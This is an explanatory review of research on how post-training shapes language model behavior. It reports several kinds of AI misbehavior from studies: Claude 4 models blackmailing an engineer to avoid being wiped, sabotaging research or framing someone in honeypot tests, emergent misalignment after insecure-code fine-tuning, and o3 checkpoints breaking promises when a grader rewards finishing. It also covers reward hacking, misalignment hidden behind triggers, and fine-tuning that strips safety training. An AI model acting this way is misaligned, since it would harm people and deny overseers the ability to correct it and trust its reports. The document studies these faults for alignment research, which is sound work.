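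Pretraining accounted for most of the performance that models could reach. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from random weights, the 7-billion-weight Olmo scored at most 1.1 percent in mathematics. Post-training raised the best scores further, SmolLM3's from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, but it mainly affected the program length needed. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Some of that effect may come from the post-training data, which included practice material for both tests used in this comparison.

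These tasks measure skill. The researchers prefer to call models "adapted" to a task, to avoid confusion with the safety literature's use of "aligned". In principle the same measure could apply to a disposition, but they did not test this. An example would be finding the shortest program that brings a misalignment rate below 1 percent on a held-out evaluation.

#### Safety at the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) did measure safety in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, but they defined "superficial" differently. They counted a change as superficial if a new output layer could reproduce it. The output layer is the last step in the network, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The researchers froze the rest of a base model and trained only that layer to imitate the finished chat model.

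| Llama 2, 7B | Base | Base with new output layer | Finished chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| True and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| School mathematics | 3.7% | 14% | 23% |

The new layer reproduced all of the safety gain. On average across models, it reproduced 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness and 58 percent of the gain in mathematics, so those two gains were partly superficial. On one arithmetic problem, the base model with the new layer set out its working step by step, as the chat model did, but it did not reproduce the chat model's correct addition. It added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

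Most of the difference between the base and chat models was in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where a refusal usually begins, so refusals are easy to add and remove. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke a model's safety training. They could restore 88 percent of the safety training's effect by reattaching the extracted output layer. Their test used openly harmful questions, and a model that refuses these may still act badly in a long agent task where no single request looks harmful.

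Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject this definition. For mathematics, training only the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to call a change superficial only when it happens in the last layer. The two groups' findings are compatible, since a change can take little information to describe and still require changing earlier layers.

### Elasticity

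In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why safety training is so easy to undo. When a fine-tuned model is trained further, it tends to return to the behavior it had after pretraining, a property they call elasticity.

Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A good predictor can store text in fewer bits because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training therefore amounts to finding a short code for the training data. A model of limited size cannot encode everything equally well, and the total code is shortest when the model favors the largest dataset.

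Now let the data consist of a huge pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller new set, and let the new set grow. Ji and colleagues derive that compression of both older sets gets worse, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

size of dataset × change in fit to that dataset ≈ the same constant for each

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. Similarly, when the same force pulls on two springs joined end to end, the weaker one stretches more.

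The derivation assumes that the model compresses all three sets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and a customer who fine-tunes a finished model does not train it on the pretraining corpus again. The result also depends on an assumed statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. Much of the evidence for the result therefore has to come from experiments.

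One of the two effects they tested for was resistance, which means that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behavior than to move back. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved three checkpoints during each run. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's responses (forward alignment) and a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, the loss in one comparison was 0.159 for inverse alignment and 0.202 for forward alignment, while the closest result was 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, training loss is an indirect measure of difficulty because it also depends on how predictable the target responses are, and earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable text.

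Rebound means that a model with more alignment training falls back faster when later training opposes it. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe replies in one experiment, favorable movie reviews in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better, dropped more steeply and ended up worse. The drop was steep at first and then leveled off, as expected if the models were returning to a resting point near the base model. Rebound was also stronger in larger models, tested from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining, tested from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. If that trend continues, corrections will become easier to undo as base models grow and are pretrained on more data.

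Unlike the negative examples in that experiment, a customer's data usually doesn't directly oppose the earlier training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore used 15,000 harmless instruction examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They ranked the examples by gradient, or how strongly each one would change the model's weights, and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 3,000 from the top of the ranking, 3,000 from the middle and 3,000 chosen at random.

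| Training examples | Successful attacks, Qwen 2.5 7B | Successful attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Top of the ranking | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The top-ranked examples also moved both models closer to their pretrained versions than the other examples did, as elasticity predicts. But Llama was still much closer to its aligned version (a divergence of 0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). Bach and colleagues also looked for the pull toward the pretrained model in the gradients, but found only a weak signal in the last layer, which they called preliminary.

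Many of the damaging examples had very short answers, such as a category label, which clashed with the aligned model's longer style. Leaving these examples out prevented much of the loss. This is evidence against rebound being a fixed property of the base model, because choosing different data changed the result by a factor of three even with the same number of examples.

### The persona selection model

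Reweighting does not predict how a model will respond to prompts outside training. Marks and colleagues try to predict this with their persona selection model. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and expects training to make the Assistant more like that character.

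The strictest version treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence about who is speaking:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × probability that this character would give the response

Suppose a base model assigns a 90 percent probability to a programmer being careful and 10 percent to the programmer being careless. A careful programmer would write a certain insecure piece of code 1 percent of the time, and a careless one 20 percent of the time. After one example of this code, the probability that the programmer is careless rises to 69 percent (0.020 / (0.009 + 0.020)). Anything else the model associates with carelessness also becomes more likely, in any kind of conversation. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to harmful behavior in unrelated conversations. They consider the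 strict version of this reasoning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

#### Evidence from inside the models

Much of the support comes from comparing the internals of base and finished models. A model's state at any point is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break this list into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on the finished model too, which suggests that post-training leaves most concepts unchanged.

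Some of the shared features concern character. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. In several other models, researchers found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. The same axis exists in their base models. When researchers pushed the finished models away from the Assistant end, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants.

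Post-training also creates some new features. In one study they made up less than 1 percent of all features, and they tend to concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the layout of a conversation. They could still matter a great deal, since refusals and honesty are among the things developers most want to control. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case current tools would miss some of the new ones.

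#### Does anything besides the persona have aims?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits fully explain a model's behavior. If they do, a developer who gets the character right will also get the behavior right. At one end of the range of views they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other end, the network has its own, possibly alien, goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve a goal that none of the characters has.

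Their example of switching is a model that developers train to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies. Or it could answer most questions as a character with knowledge up to 2025, but switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. Neither of these two characters would lie, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and a search for dishonest character traits would find nothing.

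In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences influenced text outside its own turns. The user describes two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and says that a coin toss will decide between them. The model then continues the user's text. In one version, it produced the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions, the post-trained model consistently favored the preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50–50. This rules out the idea that the post-trained model is still a pure text predictor, but it leaves several explanations open. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the network simulates.

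Marks and colleagues expect personas to remain central because post-training seems to teach little that is fundamentally new, and because adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new source of goals. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning, though they did not notice their persona-based account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

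#### A bias that grows in post-training

Sycophancy is a harder test of the account. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base and finished models from five families multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or a set of wrongly solved examples. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue and then followed the cue to a wrong answer.

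Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a finished model. In three other families, the base model had 1 to 4 percent as many flips as the finished model. Qwen 2.5 was the exception. Its base model flipped 5,580 times and its finished model 3,680 times, perhaps because the pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen assistants. Raw counts exaggerate the contrast if a base model gets fewer questions right to begin with. For OLMo 2, the researchers also had models from the intermediate training stages, and they reported the share of correctly answered questions that flipped. That share rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning.

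Gupta and colleagues then looked for the bias in the activations. In each finished model they found a direction that separated questions where the model followed the cue from those where it resisted. When they subtracted this direction, the model recovered the right answer in 7 to 20 percent of flipped cases, so the direction is part of the cause. In the bases they found only a faint counterpart. They describe the change as a "three- to fivefold" amplification, but the two figures in that ratio aren't directly comparable, because the one for the bases excludes whatever question difficulty could explain and the one for the finished models excludes only chance. A stronger objection is that the faint direction in the base and the strong one in the finished model are almost at right angles, 84 to 88 degrees apart in the four typical families.

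On a simple reading of the persona account, post-training should have strengthened an existing trait, such as a character's tendency to defer to others. The near-right angle suggests that post-training built much of this mechanism or thoroughly reorganized it. A defender could reply that a base model reading a quiz question is not simulating an assistant, so the comparison leaves out the relevant character. The study also covers only one-letter answers. In a pilot where the models reasoned first, the direction was much weaker and mostly different.

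For developers, the origin of the susceptibility matters more than its geometry. If supervised fine-tuning causes most of it, they can change the fine-tuning data and fine-tune the same base model again.

#### Post-training and human behavior

Marks and colleagues subtitled their post "Why AI Assistants might Behave like Humans". Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what the participants did. Post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 across four generations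 of Qwen.

This contradicts the persona account less directly than the titles suggest. A model that consistently plays one knowledgeable, careful assistant should predict a crowd of ordinary participants less well, because they make mistakes and use shortcuts. The gap was indeed largest for reasoning and language tasks. Still, the finished models were not just more predictable versions of their bases. Their top guesses matched people's choices less often than the bases' did, and greater predictability alone would not have changed that rate.

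Another of the study's results fits less well with the idea that a description can call up a particular character. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers barely improved its predictions of that person's responses, for both base and post-trained models. Post-training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from some of the experiments, predicted people better than its base did on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. The loss of human-likeness therefore comes from what developers train for, and another variant of the same base could reverse it.

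### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | Reweighting | Superficial alignment | Elasticity | Persona selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base almost never shows the wanted behavior | Reward alone fails; developers must add examples or partial credit | The shortest program is long | The base resists the change | Success depends on whether the base can simulate a character who acts this way |
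| Developers train on a narrow fault | No prediction for other prompts | No prediction | The fault fades with further training | The fault spreads if it suggests a bad character |
| A customer fine-tunes on harmless data | No prediction for other prompts | No prediction | The model drifts toward the base | The effect depends on what the data suggests about the Assistant |
| The next base is larger | More wanted responses turn up in samples | Programs get shorter | Rebound gets stronger | The base simulates characters in more detail |

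Elasticity and persona selection differ most clearly in how they explain the effects of harmless data. In the experiment by Bach and colleagues, the short-answer examples that did the most damage had nothing to do with safety. Elasticity explains this result better, because it is hard to see why giving a one-word label would suggest a less scrupulous assistant. But elasticity has no comparable explanation for emergent misalignment, where two sets of examples of similar size can have very different effects depending on what they imply about the speaker.

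The predictions about larger bases can all be true at once. If half a kilobyte can turn a base into a good assistant, a similarly small amount may turn it back. With every generation, corrections could then become easier for a developer to make and easier for customers and attackers to remove. An evaluation before release would detect only the first change.

The accounts also lead to different advice about a bad pretraining prior. On the reweighting account, a developer can leave the prior alone as long as the model produces the bad behavior often enough during training for it to be penalized. Elasticity implies that the model tends to return to the prior, so the developer has to protect the correction in every later round of training. Marks and colleagues recommend changing the prior itself by adding stories and descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text, so that post-training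 has a better character to select.

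## Experiments that keep the base model and change the post-training

The most direct way to find out what post-training can change is to keep the base model fixed, vary the later training and compare the finished models. Anthropic did this after staged tests in 2025 showed that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared many training sets, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so the published scenario could not have been in their pretraining data.

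### Why the Claude 4 models blackmailed

The tests were honeypot evaluations, which give a model what looks like a chance to gain by misbehaving. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email under instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an employee named Kyle will soon wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or let the wipe go ahead. In typical responses, the model wrote that the threat might count as blackmail but made it anyway, because it could no longer serve American interests if wiped. In two other scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models from other companies also misbehaved in such tests.

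Kutasov and colleagues now think this behavior arose largely because safety training left a gap, so the models fell back on their pretraining prior. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, while in the honeypots the model acted on its own through tools. The researchers suggest that, without relevant training, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They also considered that Anthropic's training in helpful and harmless behavior might have accidentally rewarded this conduct, or that training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect.

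They tested this by changing the AI's name in the research sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. But it still misbehaved often under the name Claude, so safety training had not fully shaped that character's behavior in this setting either.

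Better safety data and stories about well-behaved AIs both reduced the misbehavior. This is further evidence about the cause, but a successful correction does not prove what caused the fault. Kutasov and colleagues add that their models' behavior improved during reinforcement learning even without the new methods, which counts against the idea that safety training had rewarded blackmail. This result is weaker evidence about training for other skills, because the reinforcement learning in that experiment used only environments that target harmlessness.

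If the explanation is right, pretraining caused the fault, but Anthropic could remove most of it, at least as measured by these tests, without pretraining a new base model.

### Near-copies of the test, and advice

The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and could reach it unethically. A language model then filtered the responses, keeping those in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered its average misalignment rate on the three honeypots only from 22 to 15 percent.

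Next they changed how the assistant explained itself. They added an instruction to the system prompt when generating the responses and removed it before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty, acts openly within established rules and leaves final decisions to humans. In one transcript made without any such instruction, the assistant declined in a few words to sabotage a rival system. In one made with it, the assistant explained why altering performance records would be wrong and planned to object through proper channels. The assistant behaved well in both, but training on responses with this kind of reasoning reduced the misalignment rate to about 3 percent. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of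 examples does not explain the difference.

A third set of conversations is less like the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. One user, who protects a regional power grid from hackers, asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human authorization. The assistant, which has no tools, no goal of its own and nothing to gain, declines to pick a threshold, says that operations staff and company leaders should decide, and suggests ways to make authorization faster.

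| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, filtered for good behavior | About 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | About 1% |

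Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of them. For scale, Ai2 pretrained its larger Olmo 3 model on almost two million times as much text as the advice dataset contained.

The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. To make the advice conversations, Claude drafted a prompt, improved it, answered it and then rewrote the answer, referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the prompt improvement, the misalignment rate was 2 percent, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19 percent, almost as high as with no added training.

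Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote these conversations itself, so a model that misbehaved in 22 percent of honeypot trials produced the data that corrected it. This suggests that it already had the necessary ethical understanding but failed to apply it when acting through tools.

Judged by the honeypots alone, training on 85 million tokens of near-copies worked as well as training on 3 million tokens of advice. Kutasov and colleagues also used a held-out automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehavior. Training on near-copies lowered the honeypot score but didn't reduce misalignment on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score of the models compared.

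Anthropic had already released two models trained on near-copies of the test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way. Training on near-copies also makes the test less informative, because a low score may then mean only that the model has learned how to respond to that kind of scenario. The developer needs a new test to find out whether anything else has improved.

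### Documents, reinforcement learning and unused tools

The advice conversations seemed to work by teaching ethical principles, so Kutasov and colleagues tried teaching the constitution directly. They trained a base model on machine-written documents in the usual text-prediction format, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The document training comes before post-training in the strict sense and resembles what other researchers call model spec midtraining, but it needs no new pretraining run.

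Some documents were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave in line with it, and none of the stories were about blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on a large set of documents that emphasized the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is much higher than the 22 percent above because this experiment measured blackmail alone, in a model with only a little generic fine-tuning. The rate was still falling when the document set reached 350 million tokens, which is over 100 times as much text as the advice conversations but only about 0.006 percent of the larger Olmo model's pretraining data.

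In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to an existing set of documents. The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts. The stories reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers do not know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

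The researchers also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, and invented fewer details about it. The researchers guess that this is because a base model has already been trained to absorb facts from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach it that assistants make things up. The difference was smaller on open questions about values. The models also had not fully adopted the values as their own. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed such a gap.

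To test whether later training would remove a correction made at this stage, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-sized model, three of them with constitution documents, and gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The advantage from the documents lasted through the run, and the models continued to improve. Ji and colleagues' elasticity account predicts that corrections fade when later training opposes them. Here the later training reinforced the same behavior as the documents, so the result doesn't contradict that account. It also doesn't show whether the advantage would last through a long run of reinforcement learning on coding or other agent tasks.

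The last experiment changed the reinforcement learning environments. Most of Anthropic's harmlessness environments contained a harmful request from a user and little else. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's request but added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for the task, models trained on a mix that included these environments improved faster on the honeypots, by an amount the researchers call small but significant. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, it's unclear which mattered more. The additions made chat training look a little more like agent work and probably helped what the model had learned in chats carry over to that work.

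Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0 percent on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested mainly Sonnet-sized and Haiku-sized models, that they cannot fully explain why several of the methods work, and that their audits could miss situations in which a model would do serious harm. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

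Researchers outside Anthropic have some evidence that good behavior can spread in this way, but also that the effect depends on the base model. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios during reinforcement learning improved results on a range of alignment benchmarks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. After only 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B did better on held-out subjects and alignment benchmarks, and was harder to push into a bad persona. The gains were much weaker in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. A training method that works on one base model may therefore need new data to work on another.

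### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of fine-tuning can also make a model's behavior broadly worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned already post-trained models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the user in them asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

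The comparison with the teaching version is the most informative, because the assistant writes insecure code in both cases but the code implies different things about the assistant. This fits the persona selection model, but there are other explanations. Some researchers think that fine-tuning overwrites earlier safety training, and others think that it moves the model along a general "harmful" direction in its activations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that supporters of different explanations have tested them on different models and data, so the results do not show which explanation is right.

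Two variants with the same misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways, so they may need different corrections. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures eight behaviors separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

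#### Reversing it and preventing it

The effect is easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior. In principle, a developer who discovers such a fault can correct it for a tiny fraction of the cost of a full post-training round.

Inoculation prompting aims to prevent it. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and after training they remove the instruction. The programmer example in the previous section shows why this might work. There, one piece of insecure code raised the chance that the programmer was careless from 10 to 69 percent. Now suppose the prompt asks for insecure code, and careful and careless programmers are both 95 percent likely to comply:

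chance of carelessness = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.10

The code is no longer evidence about the programmer's character, so training on it has less reason to change the model's character.

This also matters when the training data isn't deliberately bad, because models learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and the cheating can lead to wider misbehavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that describing such cheating as acceptable during training largely prevented the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. Kutasov and colleagues applied the same principle in reverse. Training on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to "stop at nothing" lowered the misalignment rate more than training without the instruction. Good behavior despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

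Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that inoculation is only a partial remedy. They cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A model may pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt contains the trigger. The strength of the evidence that a few hundred examples reverse emergent misalignment therefore depends on how widely the researchers tested for it afterwards.

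#### How much the starting model matters

If the bad behavior were already present in the base model, we would expect any harmful fine-tuning to bring it out on the same questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights on several narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice and insecure code. They then scored 50 or 100 answers per question for harmlessness and compared the scores with the base model's.

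The average correlation between the base model's scores and the fine-tuned model's scores was about 0.3. A correlation of that size explains about 9 percent of the variation between questions. Some of that may reflect the questions themselves, because certain questions tend to get harmful answers from almost any model. Zhang and colleagues predicted the fine-tuned model's scores better from the activations that each question produced before the harmful fine-tuning. These activations explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation, whether they came from the base model or the finished chat model.

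Most of the remaining variation must come from the fine-tuning data and chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that the starting model does not fully determine the results, because different harmful datasets produced clearly different scores on some questions. One dataset used answers people wrote on a chemistry forum. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones, but both caused some.

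The researchers also tried to teach the narrow task without the wider damage by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on the financial data. None of these schedules produced a model that learned the data equally well and was substantially better aligned. Changing the data seems more promising than changing the schedule, although they tested the schedules with only one model and one dataset.

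### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can produce a different fault, in which a model tries to satisfy whatever scores its work, called the grader in this literature. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. For example, a model might decide not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice. It is then seeking reward without hacking, and its behavior is what the developers wanted. This makes the fault hard to detect and hard to train away, since there is no bad behavior to penalize.

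Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, detect it by changing what a model believes about the grader. They train two copies of the same model on machine-written documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. Each model reads about 20 million tokens, half about each party, and the documents never describe how an AI responds to these preferences. The measure is

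gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other is essential. In early trials, models that learned only what one party wanted often inferred that everyone else wanted it too.

They applied this to four checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favor of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so the model had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

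A second experiment replaces coding style with honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was therefore honest mainly when it believed the grader would reward honesty. Reinforcement learning had made its good behavior depend more on what it believed about the grader, and an honesty test that looks like graded work would not reveal this.

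These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues had only one run to study. They used short tasks and had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. When they tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, it mostly identified the right party. It also detected a difference in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Such training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

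*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, using the same method, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to cause it. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is ambiguous, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs in a way that affects its actions.

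#### Does varied training make it worse?

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest one reason why reward-seeking might grow with the scale of reinforcement learning. In the toy model, an AI can solve each task either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. If reasoning about the grader earns higher rewards at first, training makes it more common, but only until the specific skill catches up. In a single environment, the specific skill may come to dominate. With many environments, reasoning about the grader can improve with practice in all of them, while each specific skill improves mostly with practice in its own. In the simulations, reward-seeking eventually dominates if the training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

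The result depends on assumptions its author calls strong and unrealistic, such as that improving a specific skill does not help with reward-seeking at all. One commenter objected that if reasoning about the grader depends on specific skills to get anything done, there is no reason to expect training to favor it. Another pointed out that useful general skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, so transfer alone does not favor a harmful strategy.

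*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines the broader question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures cause these changes and tests it on several training pipelines and models.

The toy model's prediction about varied training complicates the advice from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that more varied safety environments improved behavior on honeypots, though both could be right. Variety may teach a model general principles, or it may teach general methods of working out what a grader wants. Either would produce the same behavior on a honeypot that the model recognizes as a test. The model's starting point may affect which it learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the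 dispositions a model has before reinforcement learning influence what the training strengthens. If so, developers should correct a model before reinforcement learning begins, while changes are easier to make.

The early o3 checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader, so a developer could try to correct that sensitivity by returning to such a checkpoint and using a different recipe, without pretraining a new base. But the developer would lose the capabilities the model had gained since then and have to repeat a stage that for some models now costs as much as pretraining.

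### Chance variation between runs

Even repeating the same fine-tuning does not always produce the same model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow.

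The training data rarely included cases where comparing words gave the wrong answer. A model could therefore do well either by comparing words or by using grammar, and chance influenced which it learned. The same could happen with a safety recipe if good principles and a shortcut lead to the same behavior in the training scenarios.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, found much larger differences with reinforcement learning. Zhong trained 60 versions of Qwen3.5-2B, a finished chat model, on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model responded to one of two follow-up questions by choosing its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The original model always identified itself as Qwen and denied having feelings. Among the trained versions, one loved the universe, one was a party loyalist and one called itself the Guardian Angel of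 China. Many claimed to have feelings, though some of those answered "yes" to almost any question.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and no developer would let a model reward itself without criteria. Small initial random differences could grow into different characters when nothing corrects them. A reward that checks answers would keep the checked behavior consistent, but the BERT result suggests that other behavior can still vary a great deal.

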